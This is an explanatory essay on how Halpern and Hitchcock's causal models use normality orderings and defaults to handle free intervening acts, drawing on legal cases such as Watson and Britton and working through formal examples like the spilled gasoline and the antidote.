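# How Halpern–Hitchcock causal models represent free intervening acts through normality and defaults

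## Intervening acts and the definition of an actual cause

Lawyers, like most people, often treat someone's free and deliberate act as the cause of a harm and treat the earlier act that made it possible as background. In a stock example, Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire breaks out. If Bob is merely careless and has not noticed the gasoline, Anne's negligence counts as a cause of the fire. If he maliciously throws the cigarette to start a fire, then on the traditional legal view he caused the fire and Anne did not. Anne's act and the physical process that starts the fire are the same in both cases.

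In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2018), Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher at Caltech, offer a formal way to reproduce this judgment. They start with an existing mathematical definition of causation, which does not reproduce the judgment on its own, and add a normality ordering, a ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal.

The definition concerns actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, gives the example of a girl who breaks a window by throwing a stone at it. The claim that her throw broke the window implies nothing about whether stones generally break windows. People usually make such claims after the fact, with blame and compensation in mind, which is why the subject is so closely connected to the law.

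### The rule and the courts

The best-known statement of the traditional view is *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who held that courts borrow their causal principles from ordinary speech. According to *Causation Outside the Law*, an essay on the book, the distinction that mattered most to them was the one people draw between causes and "mere conditions" among the factors without which a harm would not have happened. A deliberate act by a second person can turn what the first person did into a mere condition. *Causing trouble* (2007), a legal commentary, quotes their formula: "The free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. Careless Bob acts freely, but he does not know about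 the gasoline, so his act is not informed and the formula does not cover it.

The example of Anne and Bob is based on a real case, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co.* (1910). On the evening of June 14, 1907, a tank car derailed in Louisville, and gasoline ran down the gutters for hours. Toward midnight, Charles Duerr struck a match, and the explosion threw John Watson out of bed and nearly demolished his house. Duerr testified that he had been lighting a cigar and knew nothing of the gas. But the railroad had dismissed him from his job that morning, and two witnesses had heard him suggest to a companion that they go and set the thing on fire. The trial judge concluded that Duerr had acted on purpose and directed a verdict for the railroad. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky sent the case back because Duerr's motive was a question for a jury, but it agreed with the judge on the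 law. The railroad would be liable for any negligence the jury found if Duerr threw the match carelessly, but not if he threw it maliciously, because his act alone would then be the "efficient or proximate cause".

The court in *Watson* reasoned differently from Hart and Honoré. It held that the railroad could not have foreseen an act of malice. The rule about free, deliberate and informed acts applies in criminal law even to foreseeable acts, so *Watson* supports the verdict more than the principle.

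Kentucky later abandoned even the verdict. In 1983 a grocery store in the town of Louisa burned down after its employees had allegedly stacked trash against the wall up to the wooden eaves. The landlord sued the storekeeper, who relied on *Watson* because an arson investigator believed that someone had set the trash alight. In *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), the Supreme Court of Kentucky rejected as an "archaic doctrine" the idea that a criminal act always frees the earlier wrongdoer. It reasoned that such an act is no excuse when the chance of it is one of the hazards that make the conduct negligent. It added that the causal connection between the trash and the loss of the building was the same whether the fire was accidental or deliberate.

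Both decisions concern compensation, but according to Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, the common law recognizes the rule in criminal law and generally does not in tort. His leading example is a House of Lords decision of 2007. Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque had known what he was doing and had chosen to do it. The criminal cases are not uniform, however. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the House of Lords upheld a company's conviction for causing pollution although an unknown person had opened the unlocked tap on its diesel tank. In Kennedy's case, the Lords explained that they had not meant *Empress* to lay down general rules of causation.

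The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks the rule is not about causation. He argues that people choose for reasons and reasons are causes, so a choice has causes like any other event and cannot start a new causal chain. Simester accepts this argument but defends the rule on a different ground, that nobody should have the power to make another person guilty of a crime by his own free choice. If Simester is right, the difference between malicious Bob and careless Bob is partly a matter of norms, and we should expect a causal model to miss it because such a model describes only what depends on what.

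### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the dependence of each on the others. For Anne and Bob three variables will do. Let S = 1 if Anne spills the gasoline and 0 if she does not; T = 1 if Bob throws the cigarette and 0 if he does not; F = 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there is none. The fire needs both acts, so

F = min(S, T).

When two variables can each be only 0 or 1, the smaller value is 1 only if both are 1. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same equation for a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and someone drops a match.

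S and T are root variables because they depend on no other variable in the model, only on outside circumstances. The modeler can represent those circumstances with a single term U, which has values (i, j), and write S = i and T = j. F is a downstream variable because its equation makes it depend on S and T. A value of U, called a context, fixes the values of all the variables, as long as the dependences are not circular. In the context (1, 1), Anne spills, Bob throws, and F = min(1, 1) = 1.

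The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. Values on the right determine the value on the left and never the reverse, so a fire that starts some other way does not make it true that Anne spilled anything. The equation holds given the air, the temperature and other conditions that day. It is not a law of nature, because gasoline and a cigarette do not always make a fire.

The equations are used mainly to work out what would have happened otherwise. To find out what would have happened had Anne not spilled the gasoline, the modeler replaces the equation S = i with S = 0, leaves the other equations alone and solves again. The result is F = min(0, 1) = 0. Replacing an equation with a fixed value is called an intervention, and the shorthand [S = 0](F = 0) means that F would be 0 if an intervention set S to 0. An intervention can affect only variables that depend, directly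 or indirectly, on the one it sets. In Hitchcock's example, if something had knocked the stone out of the air, the window would have survived, but the girl would still have thrown the stone.

Bob's intervening act is not an intervention in this technical sense, because his throw is the value that T takes when the model runs without any intervention. An intervention also need not involve a person.

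Halpern and Hitchcock argue that their definition of causation is not circular, even though it uses a model that already contains causal equations. In their view, the equations describe what would happen under various interventions, and the definition is still needed to determine which of the events that did happen caused which.

### The 2005 definition

The oldest answer is the but-for test, which courts still use. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when two events occur and each is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the forest is so dry that either lightning or a dropped match would set it on fire. With L for the lightning and D for the dropped match, the equation becomes F = max(L, D). If both occur, the absence of either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the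 but-for test.

In 2005, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition that repairs this by testing for but-for dependence in altered circumstances, with strict limits on the alterations. The notation (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in model M in context u. The candidate cause is X = x, where X may be one variable or several, and the outcome is φ. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

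- **AC1.** The candidate and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There is a way to divide the variables of the model (leaving out U) into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w for W, such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X = x′, W = w] ¬φ: with X changed and W set to w, the outcome does not occur;
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X = x, W′ = w, Z′ = z*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually had: with X back at its actual value the outcome does occur, however many of the other settings one keeps.
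- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2 by itself.

Z contains the variables on the path from cause to outcome, and W contains the other variables. To test whether the lightning is a cause in the dry forest example, the modeler puts the match in W and sets it to 0. The 2005 definition allows this even though the arsonist did drop the match. With the match set to 0, there is no fire without lightning, which satisfies (a), and there is a fire with lightning, which satisfies (b). The lightning is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

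Without clause (b), this freedom would make far too many things count as causes. For example, an assassin might poison a drink while a backup stands ready to do it if he fails. The backup's readiness should not count as a cause of the death. The death depends on that readiness only if the assassin holds off. But the backup never actually poisoned the drink, and clause (b) allows that fact to stay fixed. If the assassin holds off and the backup's poison is still absent, the victim lives whether or not the backup is ready. The readiness therefore fails clause (b) and is not a cause.

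AC3 only removes unnecessary parts from a cause. If dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also pass the other two conditions, and AC3 removes the sneeze.

### Both acts come out as causes

In the gasoline example, F = min(S, T) and the context is (1, 1). Anne's spill, S = 1, is an actual cause of the fire because it meets all three conditions. AC1 holds because she spilled the gasoline and there was a fire. AC2(a) holds with W empty, since setting S to 0 gives F = min(0, 1) = 0. AC2(b) then requires only that the fire occur when S is 1 and any of the other variables are held at their actual values, which it does. AC3 is trivial for a single variable.

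Now put T = 1 in place of S = 1. Every line of the calculation is the same, because min(S, T) is the same function with its arguments swapped. Bob's throw is an actual cause too. (The two acts taken together are not a further cause, since AC3 rules out a pair when one member will do.)

This analysis leaves out Bob's state of mind, and T = 1 whether he threw the cigarette carelessly or maliciously. The model may be too crude, since a malicious Bob throws the cigarette because the gasoline is there. The equation T = S represents this dependence. Both acts are still causes, because without the spill there is no throw and no fire, and without the throw there is no fire. Halpern and Hitchcock's own model of the story has six variables, with separate ones for Bob's carelessness and his malice, and it also yields a cause on Anne's side and a cause on Bob's in both versions.

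This is the Kentucky Supreme Court's point about the trash, expressed in algebra. The equations are enough for anyone who thinks that *Britton* was right and that Hart and Honoré's rule belongs to the theory of blame, but they pose a difficulty for those who think the rule describes something about how people use the word "cause".

### The problem of isomorphism

Two models are isomorphic if one can pair off their variables and values so that the equations match. A definition of actual cause that uses only the equations and actual values must give matching answers for both models, whatever the variables represent. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, and it affects every definition of this type, including the 2005 one.

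One of their examples has the same structure as the wet forest. A homeowner goes on vacation in hot, dry weather, the neighbor does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. Their death required both the weather and the neighbor's neglect, just as the fire required both the spill and the throw. Several philosophers nevertheless hold that the weather killed the flowers and the neighbor did not, but others disagree.

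Another example has the same structure as the dry forest with both lightning and a match. An assassin has a change of heart and doesn't poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. The victim would survive if the coffee had no poison or had an antidote, and both conditions held. The 2005 definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, though most people would say that it did nothing. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), a paper on algorithms that compute actual causes, includes a poison-and-antidote story among its test cases and also concludes that normality is needed to filter out the unwanted cause.

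In the bodyguard's case, a better model can also break the isomorphism without appealing to normality. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that one can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. Since it never did, and clause (b) allows that fact to stay fixed, the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

The definition cannot be repaired in the same way for Anne's case. It could exclude the antidote by restricting which circumstances count, because the antidote made a difference only in circumstances that did not arise. But the fire depended on Anne's spill in the actual circumstances. The modeler can add variables for Bob's motives, his knowledge or the flight of the cigarette, but as long as the larger model still implies that there would have been no fire without the spill, W can stay empty, all three conditions hold, and Anne's act is a cause just as Bob's is. To distinguish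 Bob's deliberate act, the modeler must add something that the equations do not contain.

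## How a normality ordering admits and ranks causes

On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, a causal model needs information about what is normal in addition to its equations. The equations for a fire show that it needs both a lit match and oxygen, but not that rooms nearly always contain oxygen and seldom contain a burning match. Most people know this and rely on it when they name the match as the cause.

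Halpern and Hitchcock draw on the related ideas of defaults, typicality and normality. A default is an assumption that people make when they have no further information. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, and will drop the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Calling flight typical of birds also implies that it is characteristic of them, not just common among them. "Normal" can refer to a statistical norm, which is what usually happens, or to a prescriptive norm, which is what is supposed to happen under a rule, a duty or a design. Prescriptive norms include moral principles, laws, a company's policy on absence from work, and the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to function.

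Halpern and Hitchcock use one ranking for all of these because they think people switch between them without noticing. People often predict what others will do from a script for how one ought to behave, rather than from how often others behave that way. Switching like this can do harm, as when schools less than a century ago often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if the majority's habit were a duty.

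The formal theory uses "default" and "typical" for the values of variables and "normal" for worlds, which can be more or less normal. A world assigns a value to every variable in the model except U, so three two-valued variables give eight worlds. The ranking includes worlds that violate the equations. For example, one of the eight worlds for the dry forest has a dropped match and no fire.

### Ranking the worlds

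The notation s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Mathematicians call a relation with these two properties a partial preorder. It allows four possibilities for a pair of worlds:

- s is more normal than s′, written s ≻ s′, if s ⪰ s′ holds and s′ ⪰ s does not;
- s′ is more normal than s, if the reverse is true;
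- s and s′ are equally normal, written s ≡ s′, if both hold;
- s and s′ are incomparable if neither holds.

A modeler who calls two worlds equally normal has compared them and found neither more normal, while one who calls them incomparable declines to compare them, perhaps because one contains a broken promise and the other a faulty engine. If two worlds are equally normal, removing a minor oddity from one makes it the more normal of the two, but incomparable worlds may stay incomparable after such a change.

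Halpern and Hitchcock offer three working rules for getting from the defaults of variables to a ranking of worlds.

- If at least one variable has a more typical value in s than in s′, and none has a less typical value, then s ≻ s′.
- If some variables are more typical in s and others are more typical in s′, the two worlds are incomparable, unless the modeler can justify a comparison between the variables, for instance that one departure from the default is more serious than another.
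- Downstream variables typically obey their equations, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

Under the last rule, the consequences of typical events are also typical, and a downstream variable need not have a fixed default value. Forest fires are rare, for example, but a fire is typical in a dry forest that lightning has just struck.

### The filter and the grade

Under the 2005 definition, the modeler shows that X = x is a cause by changing X to some other value x′, setting the variables in W to w, and finding that the outcome no longer occurs. The world that results is a witness world, provided that clause (b) also holds. Halpern and Hitchcock add one requirement to clause (a). If s is the witness world and s_u is the actual world in context u, then

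s ⪰ s_u.

Under the normality filter, a witness world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. The filter does not change the equations, so it does not affect what would happen under any intervention. It restricts only which altered worlds can show that something was a cause. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed in 1986 that people who imagine an event turning out differently tend to replace something exceptional with something routine, rather than the reverse.

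A match in an ordinary room is the simplest case. Let M = 1 if someone lights the match, O = 1 if oxygen is present and F = 1 if there is a fire, with F = min(M, O). Both M and O are 1, and the 2005 definition counts both as causes, since the fire would not have happened without either. Three worlds matter here:

- the actual world, (M = 1, O = 1, F = 1);
- the witness world for the match, (M = 0, O = 1, F = 0);
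- the witness world for the oxygen, (M = 1, O = 0, F = 0).

By default no one lights a match and the air contains oxygen. F obeys its equation in all three worlds, so only M and O make a difference to the ranking. Taking away the match makes M more typical and changes nothing else for the worse. Taking away the oxygen makes O less typical and improves nothing. The ordering is therefore

The world (M = 0, O = 1, F = 0) is more normal than (M = 1, O = 1, F = 1), which is more normal than (M = 1, O = 0, F = 0).

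The match passes the filter and the oxygen does not, which is the ordinary distinction between a cause and a background condition.

Suppose instead that the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen. The default value of O is now 0, which makes the world without oxygen more normal than the actual one, so the oxygen qualifies as a cause. Most people would probably agree that it was one. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that we might still pick the match, because the match changes while the oxygen is just there. They reply that a modeler can represent this too by taking the chamber's state at some starting time as its default, which restores the original ordering.

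The filter requires a witness world to be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had considered requiring it to be strictly more normal, but dropped that rule because of elections. If A beats B by six votes to five, each of the six votes for A should count as a cause of the victory. But if every pattern of votes is equally normal, no witness world is more normal than the actual one, so under the stricter rule none of those votes would be a cause.

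The normality ordering can also grade the causes that pass the filter. A cause may have several witness worlds, and a witness is best if no other witness for that cause is more normal. The cause's grade is the normality of its best witness. Halpern and Hitchcock expect that the more normal a candidate's best witness is relative to those of the other candidates, the more willing people will be to call it a cause. They think this is why people usually name only one thing when asked what caused an outcome, and they cite experiments on norms in support.

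A chain of misfortunes shows how the grading works. A lit match aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's suffers a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. Every link in the chain is a cause of the death under the 2005 definition, but the law would be unlikely to hold the person with the match responsible. The chain depends on five root variables: the match, the rum near it, other flammable material, the insurance policy and the executive's mental instability. Suppose each has the default value 0 and the actual value 1.

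To show that the match was a cause, the modeler must keep the other four at 1, because the death depends on the match only if all of them are in place. Showing that the loss was a cause requires only the executive's instability to stay at 1, and the other four can return to their defaults. The loss therefore has a much more normal witness world and a higher grade. The match is a weaker cause because its effect required more unusual conditions, not because it was further from the death in time or space. This result depends on the 2005 definition, which lets the modeler set other variables to values they did not actually have. If they had to keep their actual values, the witness world for the loss would be a strange one in which an insured ship burns and the insurer loses nothing.

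Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, points out that one can use the grade without the filter. The oxygen in the ordinary room would then remain a cause, but a poorer one than the match. A referee objected that Halpern and Hitchcock's account does not allow a typical event to be a cause if its absence would be atypical. This objection has much less force against the grade than against the filter, because under the grade the event would still be a cause, though a low-ranked one.

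### Four positions on the unwatered flowers

The neighbor who let the flowers die is a harder case than the oxygen, because philosophers disagree about the verdict even when they agree on every fact. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, N = 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers and D = 1 if they die. The equation is D = H × (1 − N), so the flowers die only if it is hot and the neighbor does not water them. The relevant worlds are

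- the actual world, (H = 1, N = 0, D = 1);
- the cool world, (H = 0, N = 0, D = 0), which is the witness for the weather;
- the watered world, (H = 1, N = 1, D = 0), which is the witness for the neighbor's omission.

Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that they are causes like any other. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status, and Sarah McGrath thinks whether an omission is a cause depends on whether the person was supposed to act. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent all four positions without changing the equation.

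| Position | Ordering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | Only the weather is a cause |
| Omissions are full causes | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | Both are causes, with the same grade |
| Omissions are secondary causes | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | Both are causes, and the weather is the better one |
| It depends on a norm | watered ≻ actual if the neighbor had a duty, actual ≻ watered if not | The omission is a cause only if there was a duty |

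Beebee and Moore's position comes from treating inaction as always more typical than action. Its weakness is that the line between action and inaction is often unclear. Someone who survives poison gas by holding her breath could be described as doing something or as merely failing to breathe.

Lewis and Schaffer must accept that every neighbor on the street is a cause of the flowers' death, including those whom nobody asked to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that someone with this view could also rank the cool world above the watered one, as Dowe and Hall do, but by a much smaller margin. However, a preorder cannot express that margin, because it records only which world is more normal, not by how much. Within the formalism, the two positions therefore differ only if Lewis and Schaffer's ranking makes the two worlds equally normal.

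McGrath's position gives the most familiar results: a neighbor who promised to water the flowers caused their death, but one who was out of town and had promised nothing did not. However, the working rules do not rank the promise-breaker against the weather as a cause. If hot weather and breaking a promise are both atypical, the world with cool weather is more normal in one respect and the world where the neighbor waters the flowers is more normal in the other, so the two worlds are incomparable. To call the neighbor more of a cause than the weather, one must argue that breaking the promise is the greater departure from normality.

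Livengood raised a further difficulty, about a neighbor who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. She has a duty to water them, but no one expects that she will. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that people would blame her no less but would be less inclined to call her a cause, since some of the causal responsibility would pass to the homeowner who chose her. They leave the right normality ordering to further experiments and argument.

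### The antidote and the move to a partial ordering

In the bodyguard example, the bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, but the assassin never poisoned it. Let A = 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 if the victim survives, with V = max(1 − A, B). The actual world is (A = 0, B = 1, V = 1). The antidote makes a difference only if there is poison, so its only witness world is (A = 1, B = 0, V = 0).

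People normally put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, so A and B both have the default value 0. The actual world is more normal with respect to A and the witness world is more normal with respect to B, so the two are incomparable under the working rules. The witness world is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the filter removes the antidote from the causes. It also removes the assassin's change of heart, which has the same witness world. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive.

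Some readers objected to Halpern and Hitchcock that poisoning is typical for an assassin. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. The verdict that the antidote is not a cause needs little more than this. If the modeler also ranks poisoning as a more serious departure from normality than adding an antidote, the witness world still fails the filter. The antidote counts as a cause only if the modeler ranks adding it as at least as serious a departure as poisoning.

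The dry forest model has the same equations as the coffee model, with lightning in place of the absence of poison, but lightning and the dropped match both still count as causes. Each is atypical, and the witness world for either has no lightning, no match and no fire, so it is more normal than the actual world in every respect. In the coffee model, the absence of poison is already typical, and removing it makes the world less normal. Because the normality orderings of these two isomorphic models are not themselves isomorphic, they solve the problem of isomorphism for this pair.

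Halpern's 2008 version could not use incomparability, because it ranked each world with a natural number or infinity, which made every pair of worlds comparable. Higher ranks meant less likely worlds, and a witness world counted if its rank was no higher than that of the actual world. For the coffee example, Halpern proposed rank 0 for worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 for worlds with one of them and rank 2 for worlds with both. The actual world contains only antidote and the witness world only poison, so both have rank 1 and the antidote is a cause. Halpern nevertheless concluded that it is not a cause, on the grounds that the world with poison is less normal than the actual one.

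A different assignment of ranks would repair this, but the modeler would have to put the world with antidote alone strictly above the world with poison alone, an ordering that Halpern and Hitchcock say "does not seem so natural". Their 2015 journal article, *Graded Causation and Defaults*, replaced the numbers with the partial preorder so that the modeler would not have to make such comparisons. However, if the modeler declines to compare the witness world with the actual world, the filter counts this against the candidate cause, just as it would if the witness world were less normal.

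### When one variable changes what is typical for another

The rule that downstream variables follow their equations needs exceptions, as in the case of the assassin with a backup. In a small model of the story, A = 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, B = 1 if the backup does, and B = 1 − A, because the backup acts if and only if the assassin does not. In the actual world, the assassin poisons the drink and the victim dies. In the witness world, neither of them poisons the drink, which violates the equation for B. If the modeler counts this violation as atypical, the witness world is more normal than the actual world with respect to A but less normal with respect to B. The two worlds are then incomparable, so the filter excludes the assassin's poison as a cause of the death.

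Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this by treating B = 0 as typical whatever the assassin does, since poisoning people is wrong, illegal and rare. Another remedy is to add a root variable for the backup's readiness, with the default value 0. In the witness world, the backup was then never ready, and every equation holds. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that adding some variable will always work formally, but the variable may not correspond to anything real.

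An example of Halpern's from 2008 is another kind of exception. A hospital has a hundred doctors. Doctor 1 is assigned to a patient named Billy but forgets to treat him, the other ninety-nine do not treat him either, and Billy stays sick. Any of the hundred could have cured him, but only doctor 1's omission seems to be a cause. No fixed default for treating Billy gives this result, because treating him is typical for a doctor assigned to him and atypical for any other. Halpern gives rank 0 to the world where nobody is assigned and nobody treats him, rank 1 to worlds where the assigned doctor treats him, rank 2 to worlds where a doctor is assigned and nobody treats him, and rank 3 to worlds where one doctor is assigned and another treats him. The actual world has rank 2, so the witness for doctor 1 passes at rank 1, while the witness for any other doctor fails at rank 3.

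A similar problem arises when a dam holds in exceptionally heavy rain and a town survives. Dams normally hold, so a world in which this one breaks looks less normal than the actual one, and the filter seems to rule out the dam's holding as a cause of the town's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that what is typical for the dam can depend on the rain. It would not be atypical for a dam to break in such a storm, even though this one would have held in any weather.

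### Building an ordering from single variables

Even a small model has too many worlds for anyone to rank one at a time. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) describe a doctor who considers five yes-or-no variables, such as whether the patient has a headache. These give 32 possible worlds and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rank them, even if ties and incomparable pairs are ruled out. Fifty variables give 2⁵⁰ worlds. If people use a normality ordering when they judge causes, they must store it in a much shorter form.

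The companion paper borrows that form from Bayesian networks, which build the probability of a whole situation from small tables, one for each variable. The paper's tables give the plausibility of each variable's values, given the values of the variables it depends on. These plausibilities can be labels instead of numbers. Some labels rank higher than others, and some pairs of labels can't be compared. Each world gets one label per variable, and the modeler compares two worlds by comparing their labels.

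Two default rules fill in most of the tables. Under the rule that Halpern and Hitchcock call Normal Causality, a downstream variable has a higher label when it obeys its equation than when it breaks it. Under the rule they call Minimality, labels that belong to different variables are incomparable unless the modeler has stated otherwise. For the dry forest, with L for lightning and M for a dropped match, the modeler needs to write only three lines:

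- F = max(L, M);
- L = 0 is more plausible than L = 1;
- M = 0 is more plausible than M = 1.

The world with no lightning, no match and no fire is the most normal. A world with only lightning and a fire is incomparable with a world with only a match and a fire, and a world with all three is less normal than either.

Suppose the modeler also believes that arson is worse than lightning. The labels then form a single scale, in which M = 0 is highest, followed by L = 0, L = 1 and M = 1. The fire from lightning alone is now more normal than the fire from a match alone, because M = 0 ranks above L = 0 and L = 1 ranks above M = 1. The modeler has to state both comparisons, because the first does not follow from the second as it would if the labels were probabilities. If arson is less probable than lightning, its absence must be more probable than the absence of lightning.

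The comparison works only if no two labels are matched with the same one. As written, the paper requires only that every label of the less normal world have some label at least as high in the other. M = 0 could then match both L = 0 and itself, making a forest that burns after a lightning strike exactly as normal as a quiet one.

The piecemeal method also suits an argument in court. A lawyer who wants to convict someone of starting a forest fire argues that nobody could have foreseen lightning, that a statute forbade fires at that time of year, and that one should expect such an act to burn down a forest. Each claim concerns one variable, and together they give the ordering of worlds, so she does not have to present the jury with a ranking.

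There are other ways to build an ordering of worlds. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses Lehmann's method, which counts the rules a world breaks and gives priority to the more specific ones. A world with a flying penguin is less normal than one with a flightless penguin, because the rule that penguins do not fly is more specific than the rule that birds fly. Because the method compares counts, it ranks every pair of worlds, so it cannot use incomparability to rule out the antidote as a cause. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) adds a ranking of worlds from better to worse to a causal model, and derives the ranking from a priority list of single facts. As in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, the ranking does not affect what interventions do.

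### Objective equations and selected causes

Many philosophers will object that using normality to admit and rank causes makes causation subjective. People disagree about what is normal, legislatures and companies invent some norms, and other norms express moral values. Which norm matters can vary with the conversation, and normality comes in degrees. On their view, causation should not depend on any of these things.

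Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation depends on the choice of variables and the normality ordering, and deny that this is a problem. In their view, the equations contain the objective part of causation. Once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is a fact about how they depend on each other, which experimenters can in principle test by intervening. No experiment could confirm a normality ordering in the same way. Actual causation is a more specialized notion, used to assign responsibility. They suggest that philosophers expect it to be objective partly because English uses the same verb, "cause", for both actual causation and the dependence that the equations describe.

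John Stuart Mill held the opposing view. He wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to single out one. Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles. Both sides agree that there is an objective structure of dependence and that people pick causes out of it for practical reasons. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the dispute as one over whether this selection is part of the concept of actual causation or comes afterward. A philosopher who keeps norms out of the concept needs another way to separate the antidote from the lightning. Extra variables do this in some cases, but they could not for Anne and Bob.

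Two arguments also support a selective notion of causation. Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe argue that when people name a cause, they are usually looking for something to correct. A fire inspector who blames a fire on oxygen, for example, gives the owners nothing useful to change. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that people pick out the dependences most likely to hold in other situations, so it makes sense to focus on what makes a difference in normal circumstances.

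Franz Huber has proposed merging the causal equations and the normality ordering into a single ranking of worlds that supplies both what is normal and what would happen otherwise. Halpern and Hitchcock object with an example in which a department chair forbids professors to take pens from the office, and Professor Smith takes one anyway. The policy changes what is typical for Smith, since taking a pen is now a violation, but it has no effect on what he does. A single ranking cannot easily represent both facts, whereas a model with an equation for his behavior and a separate normality ordering can.

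Halpern and Hitchcock hold that people can defend and criticize defaults on rational grounds, as lawyers have to, although critics reply that the defaults remain a free parameter. In one respect, though, the ordering reduces the modeler's freedom. Halpern showed that without it, a modeler who keeps adding variables, while preserving all the relations among the old ones, can make the same event alternate between cause and non-cause indefinitely. Under suitable assumptions about normality, an added variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.

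## The model of the spilled gasoline and the thrown cigarette

In the three-variable model of the fire, Bob's throw has the value 1 whether he is careless or malicious, so a single normality ordering on that model's worlds cannot tell the two cases apart. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add variables for the two people's states of mind. Their model has six variables, each of which is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false:

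- AN: Anne is negligent;
- AS: Anne spills the gasoline;
- BC: Bob is careless, meaning that he does not notice the gasoline;
- BM: Bob is malicious;
- BT: Bob throws a cigarette;
- F: there is a fire.

AN, BC and BM are root variables. The other three have equations:

- F = min(AS, BT);
- AS = AN;
- BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS).

As before, the fire needs both the gasoline and the cigarette. Anne spills the gasoline exactly when she is negligent, which leaves blameless accidents out of the model. Under Bob's equation, he throws the cigarette in three cases. He may throw it carelessly, not having seen the gasoline, or maliciously, because he has seen it. He also throws it whenever there is no gasoline, since 1 − AS is then 1, much as a smoker might drop a cigarette on a bare road. He keeps the cigarette only if he sees the gasoline and means no harm.

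Halpern and Hitchcock admit that some of this is arbitrary. The usual story does not specify what Bob would do if Anne spilled nothing, or if he were both careless and malicious. Their results do not depend on how the modeler settles these cases.

The example is based on a Louisville case in which the jury had to decide whether Charles Duerr was lighting a cigar or taking revenge on the railroad. In the model, the context determines which is true, with BC = 1 and BM = 0 if he was lighting a cigar, and BC = 0 and BM = 1 if he was taking revenge. The equations and the normality ordering are the same in both cases.

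### Degrees of guilt as degrees of typicality

The default value of AN, BC and BM is 0. That alone does not rank one person's fault against the other's, and Halpern and Hitchcock usually avoid comparing the typicality of different variables. They make an exception here because the law already has a ranking. Criminal responsibility requires *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind, and this comes in degrees. From least to most culpable, a person may be

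1. prudent and reasonable, behaving as a reasonable person would;
2. negligent, unaware of a risk that he or she should have known about;
3. reckless, knowing what harm the act might do and going ahead;
4. intentional, meaning to do the harm.

Halpern and Hitchcock treat faults that involve greater guilt as less typical. Of the three faults in the model, BC = 1 is the most typical, followed by AN = 1 and then BM = 1. If two worlds contain one fault each, the world with the more typical fault is more normal.

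The norm in this model is prescriptive throughout, so it does not depend on how often people spill gasoline or drop cigarettes. The court in Louisville, by contrast, asked what the railroad could have foreseen.

The ranking of Bob's carelessness is debatable. It ranks as less culpable than Anne's negligence, but the only step below negligence on the scale is prudent and reasonable conduct, and "careless" is an odd word for that. The ranking makes sense if nobody would expect gasoline where Bob is smoking. If a reasonable person would have smelled it, Bob is negligent too, and his conduct belongs on the same step as Anne's.

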